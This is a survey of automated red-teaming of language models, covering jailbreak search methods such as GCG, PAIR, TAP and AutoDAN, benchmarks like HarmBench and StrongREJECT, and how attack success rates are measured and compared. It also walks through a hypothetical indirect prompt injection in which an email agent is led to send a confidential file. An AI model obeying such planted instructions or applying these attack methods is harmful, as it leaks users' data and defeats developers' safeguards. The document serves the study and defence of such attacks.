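# Automated red-teaming of language models: methods, standardisation and the gap with tool-chain exploits

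## Red-teaming, language models and agents

Automated red-teaming uses software to search for inputs that make an AI system misbehave, so that its developers can find weaknesses before somebody exploits them. The system under test is usually a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to continue the text it receives. The searching software is often a second language model. Testers mostly report the outcome as an attack success rate, the share of attacks that worked.

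Red-teaming of language models developed around chatbots, where both the attack and the harm are text. Developers now also build agents, which are language models that repeatedly call tools, such as an email account or a file store, and read the results until a task is done. An agent can do harm through its tool calls even if nothing it writes is objectionable.

### From war games to computer security

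The term "red-teaming" comes from military exercises. *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2024) places the origin in US simulations of the 1960s designed to anticipate Soviet threats. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, trace it to a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red ones for the enemy. The two accounts differ mostly in what they count as the beginning, since the second also says that the American practice took shape during the Cold War, when the RAND Corporation, a think tank, ran simulations for the US government with a red team standing in for the Soviet Union.

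By 2003, the term "red teaming" covered much more than playing the enemy. In *The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities* (2003), the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, also counted devil's advocates and independent advisers as red teams. It listed attacks on computer systems among the jobs of a "surrogate adversary". The board considered the Pentagon's record with red teams "mixed at best". One failure it described was a team that never captures how the opponent thinks and instead acts as its own side would. Software that imitates an attacker can fail in the same way.

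An early example from computer security is the US Air Force's analysis of Multics, published in 1974, when Multics was the most secure operating system on the market. Besides looking for flaws, the testers planted a trap door, a hidden way in, on the development machine at MIT, and the manufacturer unknowingly shipped it to a computer at the Pentagon. The published analysis contained a hint about the trap door, but nobody found it for roughly another year. In *Thirty Years Later*, a retrospective on that work, Karger and Schell (2002) criticised how people tested intrusion detectors, the programs that watch a network for signs of attack. Most evaluations replayed recorded traces of old attacks. They argued that a skilled attacker would rehearse on a duplicate machine and then erase the evidence, as they had done themselves, so a test with a live professional was more relevant. AI testing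 now has the same divide between static tests, which replay a fixed set of attacks, and adaptive attacks, which somebody revises in response to the particular defence.

Official usage in security is also this broad. The glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, describes a *red team* as an authorised group that emulates an adversary's attack on "an enterprise's security posture" and shows what works for the defenders in an operational environment. Such a team tests a working organisation, including its people.

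### From crowdworkers to automated search

Chatbots gave people a reason to adopt red-teaming. In 2016 Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after hostile users provoked it into sending racist and sexually charged tweets to more than 50,000 followers. For some years afterwards, researchers tried to find such failures in advance by paying people to write the provocations.

Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) did this on the largest scale of the period in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*. They recruited 324 US crowdworkers to make an assistant "behave badly" in open-ended conversation. At each turn, the worker saw two possible replies and picked the more harmful one. At the end, the worker rated the attack from 0 (a failure) to 4 (a clear success). The workers made 38,961 attacks on models of three sizes and four kinds, and by their own ratings they succeeded about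 35% of the time.

The data show how hard it is to define a successful attack. Three reviewers read each of 1,000 sampled conversations and gave their own ratings. Agreement among the reviewers and the original attackers was 0.32 on Fleiss's kappa, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. Collapsing the five-point scale into yes or no raised this to 0.49. A main finding also depended on the measure used. Assistants trained with human feedback became harder to attack as they grew larger when a trained model scored the replies for harmlessness, but the attackers' ratings of their own success showed no clear trend with size.

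Coverage was also uneven. About 50 workers produced roughly 80% of the attacks, and a few of them reused a template to earn more per hour. Nobody tried to get the models to write harmful code, although the models' training data included code. In informal tests, Anthropic's staff found a class of successful attacks that the crowd workers had missed. Hand-written attacks are expensive, and they reflect the habits of the people who write them.

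Seven months earlier, *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* by Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), most of them at DeepMind, had already automated the search, replacing the crowd with three programs. One language model wrote questions. The target, a chatbot built on a 280-billion-parameter model, answered them. A classifier, a smaller model that sorts text into categories, then marked each answer as offensive or not.

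Given no examples, the question-writing model produced half a million questions, 18,444 of which (3.7%) drew offensive replies. Perez and colleagues then trained this model by reinforcement learning, rewarding it whenever the classifier labelled a reply offensive. In the most aggressive setting, more than 40% of its questions drew offensive replies. The questions had also become much alike, with 78% containing the same word, because the training had settled on one pattern that worked.

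Both runs used the same chatbot and classifier. The figure rose from 3.7% to over 40% because the questions were generated differently, and the higher figure came from a narrower search. A developer who wants to know how a determined attacker would fare might prefer the second run, while one who wants a broad list of things to fix would learn more from the first. Perez and colleagues presented their method as a complement to manual testing, and their own comparison supports that, since people and programs wrote different kinds of questions. Of the questions that paid human adversaries had written for an earlier dataset, 36% were themselves offensive, against at most 19% for the trained question-writing models.

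The term "red-teaming" spread quickly after that. Majumdar and colleagues recall that when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, few people in AI without a military or security background knew it; within a year DEF CON, a large hacker conference, had hosted the biggest AI red-teaming exercise up to then. *STAR* (2024) adopts a definition from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, that covers products and threats to infrastructure as well as harmful outputs. *STAR*'s own method concentrates on how the model behaves in conversation, as most of the early work did.

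### The parts of a test, and the success rate

The 2022 experiments already had all the parts of a modern test. The target is the model being tested, or the whole system built around it. A behaviour is a specific harmful output or action that the tester tries to elicit, and a test case is one input meant to elicit it. The judge, which may be a person, a program or a model, decides whether the attack succeeded. Ganguli and colleagues used people and a trained scoring model as judges. Perez and colleagues used a classifier, but they point out that a short program could judge some behaviours, for example by checking for social security numbers.

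These depend on the threat model, a statement of who the attacker is, what they want, and what they can see, change and spend. In the DeepMind experiment, the attacker could send questions and read the replies, and didn't need to see the chatbot's inner workings. A rate measured against this attacker is weak evidence of how the chatbot would fare against one who could inspect or alter the model.

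The attack success rate, or ASR, puts the parts together. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, a benchmark that compares attacks and models on a fixed set of requests, give the definition that in simplified form reads:

ASR = (1/N) Σ c(f(xᵢ), y)

Here y is the behaviour, and x₁ to x_N are the N test cases meant to elicit it. The target is f, so f(xᵢ) is its reply to test case i. The judge is c, which returns 1 if the reply exhibits the behaviour and 0 if it doesn't. The sum Σ counts the successes across all the test cases, and dividing by N gives the share that succeeded. If a tester sends 10 test cases and the judge returns 1 for three of them, the ASR is 3/10, or 30%.

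In their full notation, Mazeika and colleagues write the ASR as depending on the behaviour, the target and the attack method that generated the test cases. Any ASR is best read this way, because it isn't a fixed property of a model like its number of parameters. It also depends on the judge, as the disagreement among the crowdworkers' reviewers shows.

Mazeika and colleagues have the target always pick its most probable next word or word fragment, so a given test case always gets the same reply. Systems in use often choose with some randomness, so Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari (2026) warn in *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* that a rate from one session may not recur in the next. N here is the number of test cases, whereas other studies count single attempts, or goals for which the attacker gets several tries. If the ten test cases above had been ten tries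 at one goal, with a single success enough, the rate per goal would have been 100%.

### Who attacks, and who suffers

In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and tries to make the model do something its developer forbids, such as helping with a crime. If the attack works, the user gets what they wanted, and the harm falls on other people or on the developer.

In an indirect prompt injection, a third party places instructions in content, such as an email or a web page, that an agent will read while doing an ordinary task for its user. The third party needs no direct access to the agent. The user is the likely victim rather than the attacker, because the agent acts with the user's accounts and permissions.

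This works because a language model receives instructions and data in one stream of text, with nothing that reliably separates the two. Training a model to refuse harmful requests therefore addresses only part of the problem. Forwarding a file is fine when the user asks for it, and the request alone doesn't show whether it came from the user or someone else.

### An agent answers an email

Suppose a user tells an agent to answer Maria's message about next week's budget meeting, suggest a time and attach the latest budget. The model by itself only produces text, so it relies on a harness, which is software that gives it tools, permissions, memory and instructions. When the model writes a request to use a tool (a tool call), the harness carries it out and returns the result.

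1. The harness gives the model its standing instructions, a list of tools and the user's request. The model responds with a tool call to open Maria's message.
2. The harness fetches the message and adds it to the text that the model reads next. Untrusted text enters here, because Maria wrote it, or someone with access to her account did.
3. The model calls the calendar tool and reads that Thursday afternoon is free. This is a second way in for outsiders, who can send invitations with text of their own.
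4. The model searches the user's files and opens the budget. If a supplier or colleague can edit that file, it is a third.
5. The model calls the email tool with a recipient, a reply and the attachment, and the harness sends them. This is the action that takes effect. The file has left the account and no later apology will bring it back.
6. The model reads the confirmation and tells the user that the reply has gone out.

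Up to the fifth step, the agent has only read things. If Maria's message contained an instruction telling the agent to attach a confidential file instead of the budget, and the model followed it, the closing note to the user could still be word for word the same. A judge would return 0 after reading only that note, but 1 after opening the sent folder. No single call looks wrong either, since opening files and sending emails is the agent's job. A tool-chain exploit is an attack whose harm comes from a sequence of tool calls, each of which may look harmless alone.

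The formula also applies to agents, but its terms cover more. A test case now includes the user's task and the contents of the mailbox, calendar and files. The target includes the harness. The judge needs a record of the agent's actions and the final state of the accounts.

A model's score on text replies may help predict the harm it could do through actions, since the same model often sits inside both the chatbot and the agent. A model that gives way easily in conversation may also do so when it controls an email account. Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) give reasons for doubt in *From Firewalls to Frontiers*. They argue that AI models are surrounded by layers of ordinary software, and that attackers target the weakest link whether or not it is AI. Components that are safe individually can be vulnerable in combination, while engineers can build a secure system out of insecure parts if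 they add proper controls. If they are right, an agent could be unsafe despite a low attack success rate on text, or safe despite a high one. For example, a harness that blocks outgoing attachments would have stopped the leak however easily the model was fooled.

Some researchers hold that AI is fundamentally different from other software and needs its own red teams. Sinha and colleagues reply that attackers will not respect this division, though the literature they draw on suggests that testers have. None of 99 papers on AI red-teaming reported the scanning or vulnerability analysis that security teams use to examine the software around a target, and none of 69 papers on security red-teaming reported an attack on an AI component.

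## Comparing attacks and models on fixed text requests

The simplest way to compare attacks is to give them all the same list of forbidden requests, run them against the same models and count the harmful replies. The counts can also be used to compare the models. Nobody had run a large comparison of this kind before Mazeika and colleagues released HarmBench in 2024. The models they tested are now outdated, but researchers still use the requests, and the results show fairly clearly what such a test can and can't establish.

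### How automated attacks search

Some attacks use the target's internals to guide the search. The standard example, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), adds a string of tokens (words or word fragments) to a forbidden request and keeps changing the string to raise the probability that the target opens its reply by agreeing. It narrows down which changes to try using the gradient, a calculation of how each change would shift that probability. The attacker therefore needs the target's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. GCG is also slow. Mazeika and colleagues report 20 minutes per test case against a small model on an A100, a data-centre chip. Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024) counted 256,000 queries per request in *JailbreakBench*, another benchmark. In a transfer attack, an attacker without the target's weights runs GCG on an open model and hopes that the string also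 works on the target.

Other attacks use a language model to write the prompts. In PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement), an attacker model writes a prompt, reads the target's reply and rewrites the prompt to get a higher score from a judge. PAIR only needs to send messages and read replies, as any customer can. Chao and colleagues counted an average of 34 queries against Vicuna, an open chatbot, and 88 against Meta's Llama 2, where PAIR failed on every request. Each query also requires running the attacker model and the judge. PAP (Persuasive Adversarial Prompts), a related method that needs less computation, rewrites the request with ordinary persuasion techniques and does not use the target's reply.

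Tree and evolutionary searches develop many candidate prompts at once. In TAP (Tree of Attacks with Pruning), the attacker model writes several revisions of each promising prompt and drops the weak ones. TAP needs the same access as PAIR, and uses more compute as the number of branches grows. AutoDAN starts from jailbreaks that people wrote, then recombines and mutates them over many generations, keeping those that score best. The scores are based on an open model's internal probabilities, so AutoDAN can attack closed models only with prompts developed on an open one. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, ran AutoDAN for 100 steps with 256 candidates per step.

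Reinforcement learning, which Perez and colleagues used in 2022, changes the attacker model instead of a particular prompt. It needs only the target's replies and a judge's scores, but training the attacker takes compute. Mazeika and colleagues left reinforcement learning out of their comparison because they would have had to train a new attacker for every behaviour, which their computing budget didn't allow.

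The approach that takes the least computation is to reuse a library of known jailbreaks. The attacker pastes the request into a template from the internet, without optimising anything, and sends one query per try. Templates can stop working over time, though. A popular one worked on 90% of JailbreakBench's requests against Vicuna and on none against Llama 2, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. Chao and colleagues suspect that OpenAI had patched its models against the template because it was so well known.

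### Nine tests that did not match

Researchers tested almost every new attack with a different set-up. Mazeika and colleagues found at least nine in earlier papers. One used 40 behaviours and human judges, another used 100 behaviours and a small classifier, and a third used 390 behaviours and a Chinese language model. A fourth used 42 behaviours and GPT-4 as the judge, which saw the prompt and the reply but not the behaviour being tested.

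Several papers shared a list of requests called AdvBench but measured success differently. One counted any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success, while others had an OpenAI model judge the reply. Many of AdvBench's 520 prompts also overlapped. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, found that 24 of them asked for bomb-making instructions, and Mazeika and colleagues counted only 58 distinct behaviours in the whole list.

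The least obvious difference was the maximum length of the target's reply. With a judge that searches for refusal phrases, changing this limit alone moved the attack success rate by up to 30%, presumably because a short limit can cut off a reply before the refusal comes. Nobody had standardised the limit, so an attack could look much better than its rival only because its inventors had chosen a different one.

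### The requests and rules of HarmBench

HarmBench had three aims, which Mazeika and colleagues called breadth, comparability and robust metrics.

For breadth, they wrote 510 behaviours, after using GPT-4 to condense the usage policies of four AI developers into one summary. The behaviours come in four kinds:

- 200 standard behaviours are short requests that make sense on their own.
- 100 copyright behaviours ask for the text of protected works such as books and song lyrics.
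- 100 contextual behaviours come with background text. One supplies a profile of a voter and asks for election disinformation written for her.
- 110 multimodal behaviours come with an image.

HarmBench's requests cover cybercrime, chemical and biological weapons and drugs, copyright, misinformation, harassment, other illegal activities, and a remaining category labelled general harm. The team removed requests that many people would make for good reasons, such as those for encryption code, which is useful for ransomware but also for ordinary security software. They also wanted some requests that a search engine couldn't answer. One team member searched Google for 20 behaviours from each of three lists and found answers for 50% of those from AdvBench, 55% of those from another older list, and none of HarmBench's contextual ones. The test involved only one person and 60 behaviours, but the gap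 is large.

For comparability, every attack and model goes through the same three steps:

1. The attack receives the behaviours and writes a set of test cases for each.
2. The target answers every test case, with the length fixed at 512 tokens.
3. A classifier marks each answer as a success or a failure.

Robust metrics are hard to design because attackers optimise against whatever judge the test uses. The PAIR and TAP papers used the same judge to steer the attack and to score it, so an attack could be counted as successful by exploiting the judge's mistakes. Mazeika and colleagues therefore set aside 100 behaviours for development and 410 for the final test, and prohibited tuning attacks or defences on the 410. Each set has its own classifier, and the one for the final test agreed with human labels 93.2% of the time.

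Their definition of success favours the attacker. A test case succeeds if the model clearly tries to carry out the behaviour, even if the result is faulty. Buggy malware counts, for example, as long as the reply contains actual code. This prevents a less capable model from looking safe merely because its output is faulty. But it also means that the success rate measures how often the model tries to comply, and is a poor guide to how much damage its replies could do. The exception is copyright, where the target has to reproduce the protected text, because a reply inspired by a book is hard to tell from a failed attempt to copy it.

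### What 18 attacks did to 33 models

Mazeika and colleagues ran 18 methods against 33 models, 24 of them open. These selected results give the percentage of test cases that succeeded on the text behaviours. A dash means they didn't run the attack, usually because it needs access the developer doesn't give.

| Target | GCG | PAIR | TAP | AutoDAN | Human-written templates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
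| Llama 2 7B Chat | 32.5 | 9.3 | 9.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Vicuna 7B | 65.5 | 53.5 | 51.0 | 66.0 | 39.0 |
| Zephyr 7B | 69.5 | 58.8 | 66.5 | 75.0 | 66.0 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | – | 39.3 | 43.0 | – | 11.3 |
| Claude 2 | – | 4.8 | 2.0 | – | 0.3 |

The main conclusion was that no attack or defence was uniformly effective. AutoDAN succeeded three-quarters of the time against Zephyr and almost never against Llama 2, while GCG succeeded against Llama 2 about a third of the time. Testing Llama 2 with AutoDAN alone would have made it seem nearly unbreakable.

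The evidence for this is better for open models than for closed ones. No attack in the comparison had an overall success rate above 4.8% against Claude 2 on the text behaviours. But Anthropic's interface included filters that the researchers couldn't switch off, and they couldn't run GCG on Claude 2 directly. The success rates might be low because the model is robust, the filters are good or the attacks were too weak, and the table doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

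Size made no difference within a model family. Against the 7-, 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, GCG scored 32.5%, 30.0% and 37.5%, and results were similarly flat across six families and four attacks. Differences between families were large, which suggests training data and methods matter far more. Ganguli and colleagues had earlier found that assistants trained with human feedback became harder to attack as they grew, at least on one of their two measures. Copyright was again an exception, as the largest models complied more often. Mazeika and colleagues think this is because the small models couldn't reproduce the texts.

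The contextual behaviours were the easiest to elicit. Averaged over all the models, a plain request with no attack succeeded on 46.2% of them, compared with 23.9% of the standard ones. This is uncomfortable because these are the requests where a search engine is least able to replace the model.

### Training a model against one attack

A shared test also lets a developer try out a defence. Mazeika and colleagues built one, R2D2 (Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense), which trains a model on attacks that keep adapting to it.

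Let p(t | x) be the probability that the model answers test case x with t, an opening that goes along with the request. GCG looks for an x that makes −log p(t | x) small, which is the same as making p(t | x) large. R2D2 adjusts the model's weights to make this total small:

L = −log(1 − p(t | x)) − log p(r | x) + L_SFT

Here r is a fixed refusal. The term with t grows as the model becomes more likely to comply, so training pushes that probability down. The term with r rewards the model for refusing. L_SFT is the usual training loss on ordinary conversations, included to keep the model useful.

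GCG was too slow to write every test case from scratch during training. At 20 minutes per test case, 500 steps with eight test cases each would have taken over 1,300 hours on one chip. R2D2 instead keeps a pool of 180 test cases. At each step, it draws eight, uses GCG to improve them slightly against the current version of the model, and trains the model on the result. Every 50 steps, it resets a fifth of the pool for variety. The run took 16 hours on eight chips.

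R2D2 worked very well against GCG. Mazeika and colleagues report that GCG succeeded 5.9% of the time against the R2D2 model and 31.8% against Llama 2 7B, until then among the most robust open models (their full table has 5.5% and 32.5%). Zephyr 7B is a fairer comparison because it has the same base model and similar training without R2D2. In the full table, GCG's success rate falls from 69.5% on Zephyr to 5.5% on the R2D2 model, and AutoDAN's falls from 75.0% to 17.0%. But PAIR's only falls from 58.8% to 48.0%, and TAP's from 66.5% to 60.8%. On the 200 standard behaviours alone, GCG never succeeded against the R2D2 model, while TAP succeeded 76.5% of the time.

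R2D2 had learned to resist odd strings of tokens much better than it had learned to refuse the requested behaviour. A developer who reported only the GCG figure would have been accurate, but an attacker using fluent language could still have broken the model on most requests. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that adversarial training may need several different attacks. The training also modestly reduced general ability. R2D2 scored 6.0 on MT-Bench, a test of knowledge and conversation, while a comparable model scored 6.5.

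### JailbreakBench and StrongREJECT

JailbreakBench, also from 2024, is smaller than HarmBench and standardises different things. Chao and colleagues chose 100 behaviours, 55 of them new, to match OpenAI's usage policies. Submitters state what access the attacker had, and a public archive stores the prompts, replies and verdicts so that others can check a claimed success. The benchmark standardises how people run defences such as input filters, but not the attack code, because a serious attack on a defence has to adapt to it.

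Each harmful request is also paired with a harmless one on the same topic. For instance, a request for a fake charity plan is paired with a question about businesses that have misused donations. Llama 2 refused more than 60% of the harmless requests, and Vicuna refused 9%. Some of Llama 2's robustness in the HarmBench table was therefore probably a general reluctance to discuss sensitive subjects, which improves a model's score when the measure is the number of successful attacks.

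GCG succeeded on 3% of JailbreakBench's requests against Llama 2 7B, about a tenth of its HarmBench rate against the same model. Chao and colleagues attributed such low figures mainly to harder behaviours and a stricter judge. JailbreakBench's default response length was also shorter, at 150 tokens rather than 512. Results can therefore be compared within each benchmark but not between the two. Llama 2 7B was still vulnerable to another attack, which combined a hand-tuned template with random search and had access to the target's output probabilities. That attack succeeded on 90% of JailbreakBench's requests.

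StrongREJECT addresses the question that HarmBench deliberately put aside, namely whether the reply is any use to the attacker. Souly and colleagues assembled 313 prompts in six categories that the major developers all prohibit. They kept only prompts with checkable answers, which somebody with internet access could write up within an hour. A judge model then scores each reply:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

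"Refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, so a refusal always scores zero. The judge rates the reply's specificity and convincingness from 1 to 5, and the formula uses these ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A non-refusal rated 4 for specificity and 3 for convincingness scores (0.75 + 0.5) / 2, or about 0.63. A rambling answer that stops short of refusing scores close to zero.

Some well-known attacks look weaker under this measure. An earlier paper had reported that translating requests into Scots Gaelic worked 43% of the time against GPT-4, but when Souly and colleagues repeated the attack, the replies were mostly vacuous or incoherent. They also compared several judges with human ratings of 1,361 replies. Searching for refusal phrases overstated success by 0.48 on the 0-to-1 scale, while StrongREJECT's judge was off by 0.01. HarmBench's classifier did about as well as StrongREJECT's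 on this comparison, so the two definitions of success differed less in practice than their wording suggests.

They also found that the jailbreaks that got past a model's safety training tended to make it less capable, which helped explain the empty replies. That was reassuring in 2024 but is much less so now, because strong models that comply are likely to answer competently. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried 28 jailbreaks on Anthropic's Claude models and measured the loss of performance on five ability tests. The small Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its performance on average, but Opus 4.6 at its highest thinking effort lost only 7.7%.

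### How recent models score

OpenAI adopted StrongREJECT and later replaced it. Its version inserts known jailbreaks into the company's own forbidden requests and measures the share of replies that break no policy. In December 2025, OpenAI reported 96.7% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and 93.3% for GPT-5.2-Codex. For GPT-5.2, it removed the examples on which all its models, including the older GPT-4o, were consistently safe, because the full set was "highly saturated". According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the company replaced the test before releasing GPT-5.4. The new test uses attackers that adapt over a whole conversation.

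Anthropic's reporting is less consistent. Its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 has a section on StrongREJECT. According to *Claude 4*, an online primer, the most effective attack scored 2.24% against Opus 4 with extended thinking, compared with 10.22% for the earlier Claude Sonnet 3.7. Anthropic's *System Card Addendum* (August 2025) for Opus 4.1 lists no such section, but it is short, so the omission may mean little.

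OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) still includes a fixed list of prompts, written by attacker models including an internal one called GPT-Red. Half of the prompts come from an attacker that played no part in Astra's training, which guards against the R2D2 problem of resisting only familiar attacks. The list favours newer models because the attackers wrote the prompts to beat earlier OpenAI models, which, as OpenAI points out, were therefore bound to do badly. This bias makes the card's multi-turn test, which uses live attackers, more useful for comparing generations.

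High safety scores on old jailbreaks are also weak evidence of safety against new ones. *For Research Purpose Only* (2026) presents an attack that succeeded on 75% of HarmBench's requests against GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which scored 96.7% safe on OpenAI's version of StrongREJECT. The two tests use different requests and judges, which may explain part of the gap but is unlikely to explain most of it. After its inventors disclosed the attack to developers, it did much worse against the later GPT-5.6 Sol, but it still succeeded on 36% or 38% of 50 AdvBench requests, depending on the judge.

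The broadest recent comparison, *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026), ran automated attacks on three Claude models using its own list of 7,826 harmful requests. It counted a success only when at least four of five judge models agreed. The percentages here are shares of attempts.

| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 8.52 | 5.02 | 8.75 |
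| PAIR | 7.66 | 4.70 (partial run) | – |
| PAP | 3.00 | 0.42 | 7.63 |
| Fixed disguises and templates | 0.17 | 0.04 | – |

Known tricks have almost stopped working on these models, but attackers that read the replies and revise their prompts still succeed on roughly one in twenty to one in twelve requests, usually after only one or two revisions. PAIR was the expensive attack, and Franco abandoned its run against Fable 5.1 because of the cost.

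Fable 5.1, the newest of the three models, did worst, largely because it gave way to simple persuasion. Franco used a newer attacker model against it than against the other two, which weakens the evidence of a decline. The figures also don't show how the models' defences differ. Fable 5 gave no reply to 44% of the TAP attempts, compared with 9% for Opus 4.8. Among the prompts each model answered, TAP succeeded about equally often, 9.7% of the time for Fable 5 and 10.1% for Opus 4.8.

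### Attackers that choose their own methods

If no attack works on every model, software could choose among them. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers, 2026) describes an agent from the security company Dreadnode that does this for human testers. The tester states a goal in plain language, and the agent picks from more than 45 attacks, runs them and writes the report. In a trial on Meta's Llama Scout, the agent succeeded about 85% of the time, and the testers wrote no code. The company's main claim is that the agent reduces weeks of work to hours. A single trial on one open model doesn't show how the agent would do against a well-defended target.

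*RedEvoAgent* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker that also learns from experience. It has seven tools, including GCG, AutoDAN and role-play, and up to 20 steps to rewrite a request or send it to the target. Between rounds, another model revises a short written guide to which tools to try and when. Successful runs often involve several tools, so the system credits only the one used immediately before the success. Crediting every tool would bias the guide towards those the attacker already used most. A revised guide replaces the old one only if it does better on separate validation cases.

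On one benchmark for agents, with MiniMax-M2.5 as the target model, the guide raised the success rate from 77.5% to 93.2% and cut the average number of tool uses per case from 3.0 to 1.8. It also worked with other attacker models and in a different harness. But learning from a small sample risks overfitting. On a second benchmark, a late revision raised the validation score from 18.5 to 28.1 but lowered the final test score from 28.8 to 20.8. Zhang and colleagues think the guide had narrowed to two tools. Only a held-out test set, of the kind HarmBench introduced for this purpose, could show that the revision had made the guide worse.

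### No tools, no environment, no consequences

In HarmBench, JailbreakBench and StrongREJECT, each test ends with the model's reply. HarmBench's contextual behaviours give the target some text to work from, but the target can't search a mailbox or run a program. Faulty malware can count as a success partly because no one will run it. StrongREJECT is stricter about quality, but its judge still rates how specific and convincing a reply is, even though a convincing script may not work.

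Counting attempts would treat a leak that an agent's harness blocked the same as one that went through. HarmBench also doesn't cover indirect prompt injection, because the attacker is always the user, or tool-chain exploits, because each test case ends after one reply.

Even the ranking of attacks may not carry over to agents. On HarmBench's standard behaviours, GCG strings prepared on other models succeeded 48.0% of the time on average, twice the rate of a plain request. Zhang and colleagues found that transferred GCG strings in many cases did worse than the plain request against agents. With MiniMax-M2.5 in the Claude Code harness, for example, the plain request succeeded 72.5% of the time and GCG 63.6%. They attribute this to a strange string standing out more in a working agent than the bare request does. The models were also two years newer, which may account for some of the change.

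## When two attack success rates can be compared

GCG's success rate against Llama 2 7B was 32.5% on HarmBench and 3% on JailbreakBench. Both figures are correct, but the tests used different requests and judges. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) examines when such figures support the conclusions people draw from them, usually that one model is safer or one attack is stronger than another.

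Chouldechova and colleagues treat an attack success rate as an estimate, much as doctors treat the result of a clinical trial. If 65% of trial patients on a new drug are alive after three years, against 40% on the standard treatment, doctors use those percentages to estimate the chances of future patients. Red-teamers likewise test a sample of requests to estimate an underlying probability, which Chouldechova and colleagues call the attack success probability (α).

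A sound comparison must meet two conditions. The first, conceptual coherence, is that the two underlying probabilities are of the same kind. Comparing two-year survival on one drug with three-year survival on another would fail this condition. The second, measurement validity, is that each test measures its own probability accurately. A larger sample doesn't help meet either condition, and a confidence interval doesn't show whether they are met, because it accounts only for random sampling error.

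Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2024) made an earlier, more sweeping version of the argument in *AI Red Teaming Through the Lens of Measurement Theory*, where they held that success rates "generally should not be compared" across time, settings or systems. The later paper sets out the conditions for a sound comparison. It also exempts red-teaming that only looks for examples of failure, which works as an "existence proof". A single transcript of a model leaking private data shows that such leaks can happen, and the developer can start on a fix without knowing how often they do.

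### The probability behind the rate

To pin down which probability a test estimates, Chouldechova and colleagues turn the ordinary threat model into a probabilistic one with three parts:

- The success criteria, s, determine whether a reply to a given request counts as undesirable. They call s an "oracle", since it is right by definition and testers can seldom consult it. For a company's usage policy, s would be the ruling of an expert on that policy.
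- The goal distribution, D, is the whole range of harmful requests that the test is meant to represent, with the probability of each.
- The conditions, C, cover what the attacker knows and can spend or change, such as whether they can develop the attack on the target itself.

In the notation used earlier for the ASR, the simplest version of the underlying probability is

α = P[s(f(x), y) = 1]

Here y is a request drawn at random from D, x is the prompt the attack makes from it, and f is the target. To measure the rate, the tester replaces s with a judge, c, and D with a finite list of requests. Both substitutions can introduce errors. The tester must also choose how to combine the verdicts on several replies into one verdict per request.

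Papers measure attack success rates in different ways, often without stating which they used. Some score an attack on the same requests its inventors tuned it on, and others on new ones. Some use one template for every request, while others tailor a prompt to each. Even the term "Top-1" varies. In one paper it means that at least one of about 50 variants worked, and in another it means the score of the single best template.

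Comparisons between kinds of harm have a similar weakness. If a benchmark's requests about adult content are mild and its requests about hate speech are extreme, a higher success rate on adult content may only reflect the choice of requests. The comparison would make sense if both sets of requests came from real use of the system, because the rates would then measure how often each kind of harm occurs in that use.

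### One try against 392

The main example of incoherence comes from Huang and colleagues, who in 2023 compared GCG with their own method, generation exploitation, which leaves the request unchanged and varies the settings that control how randomly the target picks its words. Against Llama 2 13B Chat, generation exploitation had an attack success rate of 89%, compared with 31% for GCG.

For GCG, the team ran 500 steps of the search on each request and judged one reply to the final prompt. For their own method, they sampled eight replies under each of 49 settings, or 392 replies per request, then used a scoring model to pick the most promising one and judged only that. The 89% therefore approximates how often at least one of 392 replies succeeded, while the 31% is how often a single reply did.

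If one try succeeds with probability p, and the tries are independent, the probability of at least one success in K tries is

1 − (1 − p)^K

With p = 0.01 and K = 392, a method that succeeds on only 1% of tries would score 1 − 0.99^392, or about 98%. We therefore can't tell from the two scores whether generation exploitation or GCG is the stronger attack. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest giving GCG 392 tries as well, using the prompts it produces on the way to the final one.

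They also reran the experiment with 49 replies per request under every setting. The one-shot rate stayed near 20% except at the most random settings, but the rate of at least one success in 49 tries (the best-of-49 rate) rose steadily with randomness, because randomness spreads the successes over more requests. Suppose two requests out of ten always succeed and the other eight never do. The one-shot and best-of-49 rates are then both 20%. If each of the ten instead succeeds a fifth of the time, the one-shot rate is still 20%, but the best-of-49 rate is almost 100%. A reader therefore can't convert a published one-shot rate into a best-of-49 rate without knowing each request's success rate.

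Repeating an unmodified request is a strong attack. In 2024, Chu and colleagues compared 17 jailbreaks, allowing each about 50 tries per request, with a baseline of unmodified requests that got one try each. When Chouldechova and colleagues gave the unmodified requests 50 tries too, the baseline's success rate against Llama 2 7B Chat reached 83%. In the original comparison, the best jailbreak scored 88% and most of the others scored less than 60%.

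The 83% and the 88% come from different judges, and reaching 83% required a temperature (the setting that controls randomness) of 2.0, twice the highest that Huang and colleagues had used. The result does mean that a new jailbreak scored on its best of 50 tries should have to beat the best of 50 tries without a jailbreak, though it doesn't show that jailbreaks are useless. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) similarly reports that several rounds of adaptive rewriting did no better than repeating the first round.

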